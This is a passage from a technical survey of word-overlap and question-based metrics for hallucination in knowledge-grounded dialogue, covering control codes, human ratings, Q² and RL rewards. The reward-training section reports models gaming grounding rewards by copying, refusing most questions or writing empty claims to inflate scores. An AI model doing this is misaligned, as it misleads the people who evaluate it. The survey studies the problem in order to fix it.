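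*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists KF1 among its metrics but leaves it out of the main comparison with human labels. The closest metric in that comparison is Knowledge-BERTScore, which compares word vectors instead of the words themselves. It scored 0.43 on labelled responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, where guessing would give 0.50. It scored 0.70 on CMU-DoG, but partly because it labelled every response as hallucinated and most of them were. These results don't carry over to KF1 directly, but they give little reason to expect it to do well.

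Kulkarni and colleagues also noticed that some Gemma models got low Knowledge-BERTScores because they tended to decline to answer, which a trained classifier and GPT-4 did not treat as hallucination. KF1 would penalise such replies too, which is a fault in a measure of hallucination but can help detect evasion. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes a small Llama model that reached a hallucination rate of 0.0%, according to an NLI classifier, by avoiding specific claims. A low KF1 would have been a reason to read that model's responses despite its perfect score.

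Other researchers have separated the two things that KF1 mixes, support and copying. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, measured faithfulness in three ways: by similarity of word vectors to K, with an NLI classifier and with a language model as judge. For copying they used a separate score,

CRE = coverage / √density

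which is high when a response takes many words from K in short pieces. On the FaithDial dataset, they compared two ways of making Llama 2 rely more on K. Context-aware decoding (CAD), an existing method, and CoDe, their own, had the same vector similarity, 67.0, and almost the same rating from the judge, 90.4 and 90.8. But CRE was 21.7 for CAD and 29.9 for CoDe. Human raters, too, preferred CoDe for creativity, 5.5 times as often as CAD. A single overlap score would have missed the difference or, like KF1, might have rewarded the system that copied more.

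CRE is useful only alongside the faithfulness scores, as the French cuisine example shows. The verbatim copy has a coverage of 1 and a density of 11, which gives a CRE of 0.30. The paraphrase has a coverage and density of 0.25, which gives a CRE of 0.50. The reversed response, which rearranges short pieces of K, has a coverage of 0.9 and a density of 1.7, which gives the highest CRE, 0.69.

*TalkFa* (2026) measures "faithfulness without copying" in a new set of Persian dialogues by comparing a vector for the whole dialogue with one for its Wikipedia paragraph. Unlike KF1, this would give credit for a paraphrase. It would probably also give credit for the reversed response, which is about the same two cuisines. Two native speakers also checked every utterance against the paragraph. For its FaithDial test, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) replaces overlap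 with Claude's judgment of whether each response is grounded, with an explicit instruction that paraphrasing the knowledge is allowed.

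## Training models to raise word overlap with the evidence

Shuster and colleagues used Knowledge F1 to measure their models after training. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, made overlap part of training, then asked people whether the replies had become more faithful. They measured overlap with lexical precision, the precision half of Knowledge F1, which is the share of the response's words that appear in K.

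Rashkin and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5 on the 73,571 wizard replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. Each model received the conversation and K, the sentence the wizard had clicked. But many of the replies were poor examples of faithfulness: 44% of them used the first person, their average lexical precision was 0.43, and an NLI classifier labeled only 23% as entailed by K. A model that imitates them learns to invent personal experiences as well as to pass on facts. The researchers wanted a model that learned from all the replies but wrote only factual ones.

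### Control codes and resampling

A control code is a marker at the start of the model's input that describes the kind of output to write. The idea comes from an earlier language model called CTRL, and later papers use that name for this dialogue method too. Rashkin and colleagues used three codes:

- **Voice:** whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun, according to a word list.
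- **Lexical precision:** high, medium or low, with a third of the training replies in each group.
- **Entailment:** whether the NLI classifier predicts that K entails the reply. Neutral and contradictory replies both count as not entailed.

During training, a program assigns codes to each human reply. Suppose K is "red hair (or ginger hair) occurs naturally in 1–2% of the human population". If the wizard wrote "I wish I had it!", the codes are first person, low precision and not entailed. For the reply "Red hair occurs in 1–2% of the population", they are no first person, high precision and entailed. The model receives the codes together with K and the conversation, and learns which kind of reply goes with which codes.

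When the model writes a new reply, there is no human reply to measure, so the codes are always set to no first person, high precision and entailed. The model imitates the human replies that had those codes and is never penalized for a low score.

A second method, resampling, needs no retraining. The program draws a reply, checks it against the three measures and draws again if it fails, up to ten times. On the test set for familiar topics, the classifier judged 45.1% of plain T5's replies entailed, 74.7% with resampling, 89.0% with codes and 94.0% with both. Resampling alone probably helped less than codes because it works only if acceptable replies are fairly common. If each draw has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass 65% of the time. If the chance is 50%, one almost always will.

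The next table shows what each code did for T5 on the development data. All figures are percentages.

| Codes | Replies without first person | Lexical precision | Predicted entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| Voice | 99.4 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Lexical precision | 63.3 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Entailment | 80.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| All three | 99.9 | 84.2 | 89.4 |

Each code improved all three measures. The entailment code raised lexical precision slightly more than the precision code did. In this dataset, most replies that the classifier labels as entailed seem to reuse the wording of K, so a model that learns to write entailed replies also learns to reuse words.

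A model given only one code could still hallucinate. With only the code for high precision, T5 answered a red-haired user with "i have a red hair" and then copied the rest of the fact. Ten of the reply's 14 words occur in K, so its precision is 0.71 even though T5 invented the claim about having red hair.

A simpler method did about as well as the codes. Rashkin and colleagues trained T5 without codes on only the 12,000 or so human replies that met all three conditions. On the test set, this model had a lexical precision of 85.6% and the classifier judged 91.9% of its replies entailed, compared with 84.3% and 89.0% for the model with codes. Codes let one model switch between styles, which the filtered model cannot do. But most of the gain seems to come from choosing which human replies the model imitates, and FaithDial later went further by correcting the replies themselves.

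### What the raters found

Rashkin and colleagues point out that the automatic scores favour their own models, because they used the same measures to produce the codes. They therefore relied more on human ratings. Three people rated each of 100 replies per system from 1 to 5 for relevance (whether the reply naturally answers the previous message), faithfulness (whether the document supports all of it) and objectivity (whether it contains only factual information).

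| System | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia model | 4.61 | 2.48 | 2.26 |
| dodecaDialogue | 4.73 | 4.37 | 3.92 |
| T5 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| T5 with codes | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| T5 with resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| T5 with both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

The codes raised the faithfulness rating from 3.66 to 4.64 and lowered the relevance rating from 4.84 to 4.66. This is good evidence that the method reduces hallucination, since the raters did not see the codes or the scores. However, the automatic measures did not always match the human ratings. Adding resampling to the codes raised predicted entailment from 89.0% to 94.0%, but the faithfulness rating fell to 4.42, a statistically significant drop.

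Across all the rated replies, lexical precision correlated with faithfulness at 0.83. The entailment verdict correlated less strongly, at 0.68, perhaps partly because it is only a yes or a no. A correlation of 0.83 is very high for a count of shared words, but the replies came from six systems, ranging from one that often ignored K to one that followed it closely. Such systems are easier to tell apart than replies from a single system. Lexical precision correlated with relevance at only 0.05, so it gives practically no information about whether a reply suits the conversation.

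Rashkin and colleagues also warn that a response can drop the word "not" and still have high precision. If K is "Tomatoes are not native to Italy" and the response is "Tomatoes are native to Italy", every word of the response occurs in K, so precision is 1.00. Knowledge F1 would be lower, at 10/11 or 0.91, because the response omits one word of K.

One of their examples shows a similar error. A user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. According to K, the concept came from Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois. The dodecaDialogue model answers "yes" and then repeats most of K. Ten of its 11 words occur in K, for a precision of 0.91, but the other word, "yes", makes the answer wrong. GPT-2 with resampling begins with "no, but" and gives the same facts, which makes its answer correct, but it scores lower, at 0.86.

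### Copied evidence in place of an answer

The model with codes could also be faithful but unhelpful. In a conversation about the perfume Chanel No. 5, the user asks when the chemist made it. According to K, Coco Chanel felt the time was right for a scent that would "speak to the liberated spirit of the 1920s". Plain T5 replies "he was making it in the 1920s", which is clumsy but answers the question. T5 with codes repeats all 27 words of K. This reply has a precision of 1.00, compared with 3/7, or 0.43, for the direct answer.

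In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues measured how common such replies are. They trained GPT-2 with and without the control codes on three datasets. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model on each dataset, using the five labels from that paper. The table combines "hallucinated" and "partly hallucinated" and leaves out the few generic replies. "Faithful" covers only supported replies that also suit the conversation.

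| Dataset | Model | Hallucinated (%) | Faithful (%) | Uncooperative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT-2 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Topical-Chat | GPT-2 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| | GPT-2 with codes | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the codes cut hallucination by more than half, to well below the rate in the human replies. But faithful replies rose by only 7.8 percentage points, while uncooperative ones rose by 38.4. Dziri and colleagues found that most of the uncooperative replies copied much or all of K without adapting it to the conversation. The training therefore reduced hallucination mainly by replacing invented content with copied text. None of the three codes depends on what the user said, so they do nothing to discourage such copying.

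The type of hallucination that remained also changed. Plain GPT-2 mostly invented opinions and experiences, while the model with codes, which avoids the first person, mostly invented objective statements. Users may find these harder to recognise, because a false date looks like information in a way that a chatbot's claim to love spaghetti does not.

The linguists found 42.0% of replies uncooperative, whereas raters had given T5 with codes 4.66 out of 5 for relevance. The two evaluations used different base models and asked different questions. A recited sentence on the right topic can look like a natural reply to someone rating it on a scale, but a linguist who must choose one label will notice that it doesn't respond to the user. The true harm to conversation probably lies between the two results, and the T5 ratings alone would have made it look negligible.

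### Measuring copying and balancing it against support

A measure of copying can at least show when a response has high precision because it recites the evidence. The next table gives K-Copy scores for the Chanel sentence, using the edit-distance measure from Choi and colleagues with edits counted in words. It also gives density for comparison.

| Reply | Lexical precision | K-Copy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
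| All 27 words of K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.0 |
| The first 12 words of K | 1.00 | 0.44 | 12.0 |
| All of K, then ten other words | 0.73 | 0.73 | 19.7 |
| he was making it in the 1920s | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.7 |

K-Copy works well for detecting replies that repeat the whole of K, but it misses replies that copy only part of it, while Density detects both. Neither metric measures whether the copied words were a good answer. If the user had asked why Chanel launched the perfume, repeating the sentence verbatim would have been reasonable.

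An average can also hide copies. FUDGE's average of 54% was well below the warning level that Choi and colleagues suggest, although raters marked 21% of a sample of its replies as unnatural copies. If all of those were exact copies, an average of 42% across the other replies would still give 54% overall. The share of replies above some limit would be more informative than the mean.

Their results also suggest that a model can be well grounded without copying much. Training Flan-T5-XL on the human replies barely changed its K-Copy, from 37.1% to 37.8%, but raised its UniEval groundedness score from 75.7 to 95.2. The method that copied most, with a K-Copy of 56.6%, had a groundedness score of 87.9.

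Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, tried to measure support and fit with the conversation together. They scored support as an NLI classifier's probability of entailment, and fit as the probability that DialoGPT, a general dialogue model, gives to the reply as the next turn. They rescaled both scores so that a verbatim copy of K gets 1 for support and 0 for fit, while a DialoGPT reply written without K gets 0 and 1. The harmonic mean of the two scores is then 0 in both cases.

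It was easy to raise either score by letting the other fall. When Chawla and colleagues hid words of the conversation from T5, its replies scored higher for support, and when they hid words of K, the replies scored higher for fit. They used the same model throughout and changed only which words it could see.

Chawla and colleagues also retested the control codes, using human ratings scaled from 0 to 1. The automatic support score was 0.862 with codes and 0.639 without, but human ratings of support were 0.907 with codes and 0.880 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fit fell from 0.761 to 0.718 with the codes. One likely reason for the small difference in human support ratings is that plain T5 was more faithful here than in 2021. They used beam search and found that random sampling gave less support.

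The dialogue system PLEDGE writes a short plan, such as a list of keywords, before each reply. An editor then changes the plan so that the reply will score better on two automatic measures. For keyword plans, nine rounds of editing raised the harmonic mean of these measures from 0.455 to 0.479, but the mean of the human ratings fell slightly, from 0.822 to 0.811. Edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, and DialoGPT assigns such replies high probability. One reply about iguanas lost its opening "i'm not sure, but i do know that" and became a plain "yes". The human replies in the dataset had a harmonic mean of 0.231, lower than that of any trained system, so pushing a model's score toward the maximum does not make it talk more like a person.

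### The case for precision alone

Precision has worked better as a measure of models that were not trained to raise it. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues proposed it again as K-Precision in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). They argue that support is asymmetric, since a good answer may contain only a small part of the passage. Knowledge F1 penalizes the answer for every part of the passage it leaves out, as it did with the human replies in CMU-DoG.

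Adlakha and colleagues had people judge answers by four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to questions from three datasets, one of them conversational. Of the 544 answers left after cases with an irrelevant passage were removed, people judged 85.3% fully supported. The table gives the rank correlation of several scores with these judgements.

| Score | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
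| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| Hallucination classifier trained on dialogue | 0.11 |
| Knowledge F1 | −0.10 |
| Recall of K | −0.14 |

K-Precision measured faithfulness almost as well as GPT-4 at almost no cost, while Knowledge F1 did slightly worse than chance. This is a strong argument for dropping recall from the metric when the questions are factual and the passage is long.

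The correlation is still well below the 0.83 that Rashkin and colleagues found, but the two figures are different statistics on different scales, and they come from different systems. Most of these answers were faithful, so the score had to detect a minority of errors, many of them small. In one example, the passage gives a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 writes "about 10-15 miles per hour". Adlakha and colleagues note that partly supported answers tended to follow the passage's wording with slight changes like this one, which barely affect word overlap.

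K-Precision can also score refusals too low. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", Adlakha and colleagues added that phrase to the passages so that a refusal would count as faithful. But Llama 2's refusals often included an explanation of why it could not answer, which shared few words with the passages, so its K-Precision fell even though its responses were more cautious.

They acknowledge that a model can inflate its score by copying everything in its input. To guard against this, they add a second test with an irrelevant passage, where a good model should decline to answer. This would catch a model that copies indiscriminately, but not one that recites the passage only when the topic matches, as in the Chanel example.

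*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) uses the name K-Precision for a different measure, a yes-or-no check of whether the documents discuss every point in an answer. This check can therefore accept a paraphrase, and its values are not comparable with earlier K-Precision scores.

### Grounding scores as rewards

Control codes make a model imitate some human-written replies, but reinforcement learning can push it further from human writing. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. If the program rewards copying, the model can learn to copy far more than any person would.

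Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show this for long answers to questions. Their reward does not count words. It is the share of an answer's sentences that a trained checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five words or more. If ρ is the share of copied sentences in an answer, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and other sentences that are supported, then

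reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, human annotators marked 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences as unsupported. At these rates, raising the share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on this reward, alone and with two common remedies. One penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and the other penalizes copying. All figures except length are percentages.

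| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Refusals | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The first model copied a few words and stopped, and the one with the copy penalty refused most questions. Many of its remaining sentences were empty, meaning that the question alone supported them. All three methods nevertheless appeared to work when judged by reward alone. A separate copying score therefore helps to diagnose copying, but subtracting it from the reward can create a new problem.

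Pham and colleagues propose crediting individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model worded it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across five test sets, the share of copied words for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 28.1% to 22.2%, and the number of supported sentences in its own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. In a human check of a Llama model, unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the copy test matches exact strings, so a close paraphrase passes. The trained models also refuse less often even when the passages do not contain the answer.

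*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem in small reasoning models. A checker scored each reasoning sentence +1 if the context supported it and −1 if not. The models began to write correct steps that added no information, so training also needed a penalty for such steps.

Word overlap itself has worked better as a reward when it applies to a model's reasoning instead of its reply. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, studied models that copy long stretches of a prompt into their reasoning before they answer. They used the reward

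R = correct + α × overlap with the key evidence − β × overlap with the rest

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and overlap is the share of short word sequences that also occur in that part of the prompt. Compared with training on correctness alone, this improved average results on five benchmarks by up to 4.6 points and also reduced copying. The method needs to know in advance which passages matter, and the user doesn't have to read the copied text.

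Other systems separate the evidence from the answer. *GRACE: Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence* (2026) has the model quote its evidence in one field and answer in another, and rewards word overlap between each field and its correct text. Word overlap suits the evidence field because that field should contain a verbatim quotation. *LongRLVR* (2026) scores passage numbers instead of words. The model lists the numbers of the passages it used, and the reward is an F-score over that list. The full reward is available only if the answer is also correct.

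Rewarding only the match with a reference answer can make grounding worse. In *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (2026), a different project with the same name, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way raised its answer F1, but the faithfulness of its reasoning, as scored by one judge model, fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both scores.

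There is less evidence for dialogue. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* combined eight terms in one reward, including entailment with a weight of 5, entity overlap with a weight of 3 and a penalty of 10 for citing a passage that does not exist. Training with this reward gave a marginal gain over ordinary training on example replies, but it ran for only 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence of how a longer run would affect the replies.

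In some settings copying is the goal. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that a medical answer should quote its source, because a quotation is easy to check and leaves less room for distortion. They filtered answers for support, relevance and fluency, then trained models to favour those with high coverage and density. With only 365 training examples, a Llama model reached 92.8% accuracy on the counterfactual contexts of FaithEval, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. Learning to quote seems to have made the model rely on its context over its memory. All their tests used single questions, so they do not show how such a model would handle a conversation where the user asks for something the quoted sentence doesn't directly state.

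## Q²: comparing answers instead of words

Word overlap barely changes when a single fact in a response is wrong, as in the reversed sentence about French cuisine. Honovich and colleagues, who collected that sentence, proposed Q², which compares answers instead. Like FeQA, it generates questions from the response and checks whether the answers in K are the same.

The idea comes from research on summarization. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, applied it to a summary and its source article. Their metric and FeQA match the answers word by word, so "LA" and "Los Angeles" count as different. Q² compares the answers with an NLI model instead.

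### From a response to a score

1. A program marks the named entities and noun phrases in the response.
2. For each marked phrase, a T5 model writes five questions that the phrase should answer.
3. A question-answering model tries each question on the response itself. If it does not return exactly the marked phrase, Q² discards the question. Q² also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your", because K need not support opinions. It keeps the best remaining question for each phrase.
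4. The same model answers the remaining questions from K. It can also report that K has no answer.
5. Q² scores each pair of answers from 0 to 1 and takes the average.

The scoring rule for step 5 is:

| Answer from K, compared with the phrase in the response | Score |
|---|---|
| The same words | 1 |
| Different words, NLI result "entailment" | 1 |
| Different words, NLI result "neutral" | word F1 between the two answers |
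| Different words, NLI result "contradiction" | 0 |
| No answer in K | 0 |

The NLI model receives the question along with each answer. For example, the premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" and the hypothesis is the same question followed by "LA". If no questions remain after step 3, Q² instead runs the NLI model on the whole response and K, and gives 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

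One of the paper's examples comes from a conversation about giant pandas. K was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species". The dodecaDialogue system replied that it wasn't sure, but did know that "they are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² marked "vulnerable species" and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer from K was "conservation", so the question scored 0. (The rule gives 0 here whether the NLI result is contradiction or neutral, because the two answers share no words.)

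Knowledge F1 scores the false reply above the correct one in this example. Without its hesitant opening, the false reply has six words, three of which occur in K, so its Knowledge F1 is 6/15 = 0.40. The correct reply, "they are reliant on conservation", shares only two words with K and scores 4/14 = 0.29.

### Errors outside the marked phrases

Q² generates questions only about entities and noun phrases, but it can still catch errors in other words. In another example, K describes coffee as slightly acidic and the response says "coffee is very acidic". The wrong word is "very", but Q² marked "coffee" and generated the question "What is very acidic?" The question-answering model found no answer in K, so the response correctly scored 0.

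Honovich and colleagues consider it a major advantage that a developer can see the reasons for a Q² score by reading the questions and both sets of answers. This works well for the panda example. In the coffee example, the output shows that something is wrong but flags "coffee" instead of "very".

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* that such misplaced flags are common in summarization. They tested two question-based metrics on summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. In one example, the summary correctly mentions collecting matchbox labels but adds "for the past 15 years", which the article does not support. The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article has no answer to that, so the metric wrongly flags the labels.

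Simply checking whether each content word occurs in the source located errors better than either metric on every dataset tested. About 26% of the wrong words were outside entities and noun phrases. Human-written questions did not solve the problem either, because short questions are often too vague and longer ones tend to repeat the error. Q²'s output is therefore useful for finding out why a response scored low, but it is weak evidence about which words are wrong.

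### The annotated responses

To test Q², three of its authors labelled responses by dodecaDialogue and MemNet on Wizard of Wikipedia. They read until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent responses from each system, then labelled the other system's responses in the same contexts. This gave 1,088 responses in 544 contexts. All three labelled a sample of 100 responses, and their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.853 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

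The next table gives mean scores for the 150 responses of each kind and for 150 random ones.

| Responses | Word overlap with K | Q² without NLI | Q² | Questions with no answer in K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodecaDialogue, inconsistent | 0.299 | 0.159 | 0.238 | 54.9 |
| dodecaDialogue, random | 0.325 | 0.349 | 0.496 | 29.8 |
| dodecaDialogue, consistent | 0.426 | 0.516 | 0.696 | 15.3 |
| MemNet, inconsistent | 0.270 | 0.123 | 0.135 | 62.0 |
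| MemNet, random | 0.337 | 0.387 | 0.448 | 32.1 |
| MemNet, consistent | 0.526 | 0.661 | 0.756 | 9.9 |

For dodecaDialogue, consistent and inconsistent responses differ by 0.458 on Q² and by only 0.127 on overlap. The NLI comparison helped most with this system, perhaps because dodecaDialogue reworded K more than MemNet did.

A metric can misclassify single responses even when the means are far apart, because individual scores can vary widely around each mean. Q² produced a little over two questions per response, so one bad question can move a score from 1 to 0.5. Honovich and colleagues therefore also tested Q² on single responses, counting each one with a score of 0.5 or less as inconsistent. Q² classified 77.3% of responses correctly, compared with 73.1% without the NLI comparison and 65.3% for the NLI model alone.

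Half of the responses in this test were inconsistent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Q² caught 86.7% of the inconsistent responses but also flagged 32.1% of the consistent ones. If a system made fewer errors, with only 100 inconsistent responses in 1,000, and these rates still held, Q² would flag 87 of the inconsistent responses and 289 consistent ones. Fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Honovich and colleagues chose the threshold arbitrarily, and a better one might improve these figures somewhat.

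A later comparison of metrics, *TRUE* (2022), rebuilt Q² with much larger models and tested it on the same 1,088 responses. The rebuilt Q² had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for word F1. Even with a threshold fitted to the same responses, word F1 classified 61.4% of them correctly, hardly better than the 57.7% from calling every response consistent.

*TRUE* also includes a good test of reversed facts, PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that use almost the same words, many made by swapping words. In one sentence of a pair, Tommy Lee produces the tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays drums, and in the other their roles are exchanged. Mean word F1 was 0.938 for pairs that agree in meaning and 0.934 for those that do not, so the AUC of word F1 was 0.51, practically chance, while Q² reached 0.90. But ROUGE-L, an overlap score that considers word order, reached 0.82, so ignoring order causes much of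 the problem with swaps. Order did not help much with the dialogue responses, where the AUC of ROUGE-L was 0.67.

### Comparing systems and judging single responses

Developers often want to know which of two systems hallucinates less, and a metric does not have to be right about every response to be useful for this. Honovich and colleagues tested whether metrics could rank five simulated systems, in which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of responses were inconsistent. For each system, they drew 350 contexts at random, with repetition, from the 244 that had one consistent and one inconsistent response. They then ranked the systems by a metric's average score and compared that ranking with the true one. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times.

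| Metric | Mean rank correlation with human labels | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Q² without NLI | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1 |
| NLI on the whole response | 0.92 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Word overlap with K | 0.88 | 0.50 to 1 |
| BLEU against K | 0.31 | −0.70 to 1 |

With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so Q² must have ranked them in exactly the right order in at least about 80% of the repetitions. The overlap ranking was typically off by a little more than one such swap, which is still good for a metric so weak on single responses.

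Averaging explains the difference. Using the dodecaDialogue means, a system with a share c of inconsistent responses has an expected overlap of

0.426 − 0.127c

which is 0.420 for the system with 5% and 0.394 for the one with 25%. Suppose that the scores of single responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A random consistent response then outscores a random inconsistent one only about 67% of the time. The average of 350 responses has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√350, or 0.011, so the system with 5% outscores the one with 25% about 95% of the time. The metric is equally poor at judging each response in both cases, but most of its random errors cancel out in the average.

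Systematic errors do not cancel out. The simulated systems drew their responses from the same pool, so they differed in their share of inconsistent responses but hardly at all in length, style or copying. Real systems do differ in these ways, which can bias a metric. Knowledge F1, for example, ranked ChatGPT below a model that copied more and was less well grounded, and a larger test set would only have made that wrong ranking look more certain.

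Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured the two kinds of error separately. ROUGE disagreed with human ratings of overall quality about which of two summarization systems was better in 29.6% of cases, and almost all of this disagreement came from systematic error. In machine translation, however, some metrics identified the better system more reliably than a small human evaluation did, because a few human ratings vary so much by chance.

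Overlap metrics are least reliable for comparing similar systems. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) used density to rank 16 summarization systems by faithfulness. Density ordered 81% of all pairs correctly, about as well as a trained classifier, but only 40% of pairs among the systems that were both faithful and abstractive, which is below chance. These systems all copied little, so copying could not distinguish the more faithful ones. Coverage ordered 57% of all pairs correctly and 27% within this group. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) similarly found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement is near 0 for pairs of systems whose scores differ as little as they usually do in practice.

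The result of 0.88 therefore supports using overlap for a limited purpose, such as comparing two versions of one model on several hundred responses when their style has not changed and the expected difference is large. It gives no reason to trust the score of a single response, which a program might use to decide whether to show that response to a user. *TRUE* makes the same objection to correlations between systems in general and recommends testing metrics on individual examples.

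### Small talk, pronouns and missing questions

Many of Q²'s errors come from the conversational parts of a response. In a conversation about colours, K was "Purple is a color intermediate between blue and red", and dodecaDialogue replied "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The reply is faithful apart from a harmless opinion. But one of the two valid questions generated from it was "What is purple?", with the answer "my favorite color". The filter missed this because it checks for "my" only in the question.

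Suppose the other question scores 1 and the answer from K is "a color intermediate between blue and red". If the NLI result is contradiction, the reply gets 0.5 and counts as inconsistent. If it is neutral, the word "color" gives an F1 of 0.2, so the reply gets 0.6 and counts as consistent. The verdict on a faithful reply thus depends on whether the NLI model classifies an opinion about purple as a contradiction or as neutral.

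Averaging can also hide an error. A long response with nine correct answers and one invented one scores 0.9. *TRUE* suggests taking the lowest score instead of the average, but this would produce more false alarms and worsen the result in the purple example.

Q² does not use the conversation, so pronouns are a problem. Many questions about sentences such as "he won an album of his own in 2015" fail the filter. In early experiments, Honovich and colleagues added a program that replaces pronouns with names, and more responses then had a valid question. Without the conversation, Q² would probably also have missed the wrong "yes" about George Foreman's grill, because any questions about the copied part of that reply would have had matching answers.

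Only 6% to 8% of the hand-picked responses had no valid question, compared with about 20% of random responses, mostly because of small talk. The fallback determines the score for these responses. A reply such as "I'm not sure about that" is neutral with respect to K, so it gets 0.5 and counts as inconsistent, although it invents nothing. If a system makes a lot of small talk, its overall score would move towards 0.5 regardless of the quality of its factual statements.

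The paper also describes the fallback inconsistently, with the response as the premise and K as the hypothesis in one passage and the reverse in another. The guide to the published code, orhonovich's *q-squared*, also uses the response as the premise. With that order, a response that copies K and adds an invented fact entails K and scores 1, while a faithful response that uses half of K would usually be neutral. The same order may have weakened the NLI baseline's result of 65.3%. *TRUE* used K as the premise and a much larger NLI model, which reached an AUC of 0.73 on these responses, compared with 0.81 for Q². Averaged over nine datasets from several tasks, however, that model and Q² performed about equally well.

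### Dependence on the component models

Each step relies on a model that can fail. *QAFactEval* (2021), a question-based metric for summaries, tests different options for each component and notes that a badly formed question can lower the score even if the text is faithful.

Honovich and colleagues replaced the question generator and the question-answering model, one at a time, with smaller ones. The correlation in the system-level test stayed between 0.97 and 0.98, so comparisons made with a single version of Q² seem robust. The scores changed more. With the smaller question generator, the mean for consistent dodecaDialogue responses fell from 0.696 to 0.601. Based on the means in the table, a system would need about 21 more inconsistent responses per hundred for its score to fall that much. The smaller question-answering model raised every mean, possibly because it guessed more often when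 K had no answer. Q² scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same models.

Q² is also slow. Scoring 150 responses on four processors took an hour and a half to two hours, or roughly 40 seconds each, while a word count is practically instant. Any gain in accuracy over a word count depends on the data. In the comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, agreement between Q² and human labels ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 across five sets of responses, and in *TRUE*, plain word F1 did better than Q² on BEGIN.

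## BEGIN: testing the metrics on 12,000 labelled responses

The main tests of Q² used 1,088 responses by two systems trained on one dataset. BEGIN has more than eleven times as many responses and covers three datasets. Dziri and colleagues built it to test whether eight metrics could recognise a response that K supports, and whether their performance depended on the wording of the response or the length of K. They published a first version in April 2021 and a much larger one in June 2022.

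### Four models and three labels

The responses come from four models, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat:

- GPT-2
- T5
- DoHA, a version of BART that attends to the document and the conversation separately
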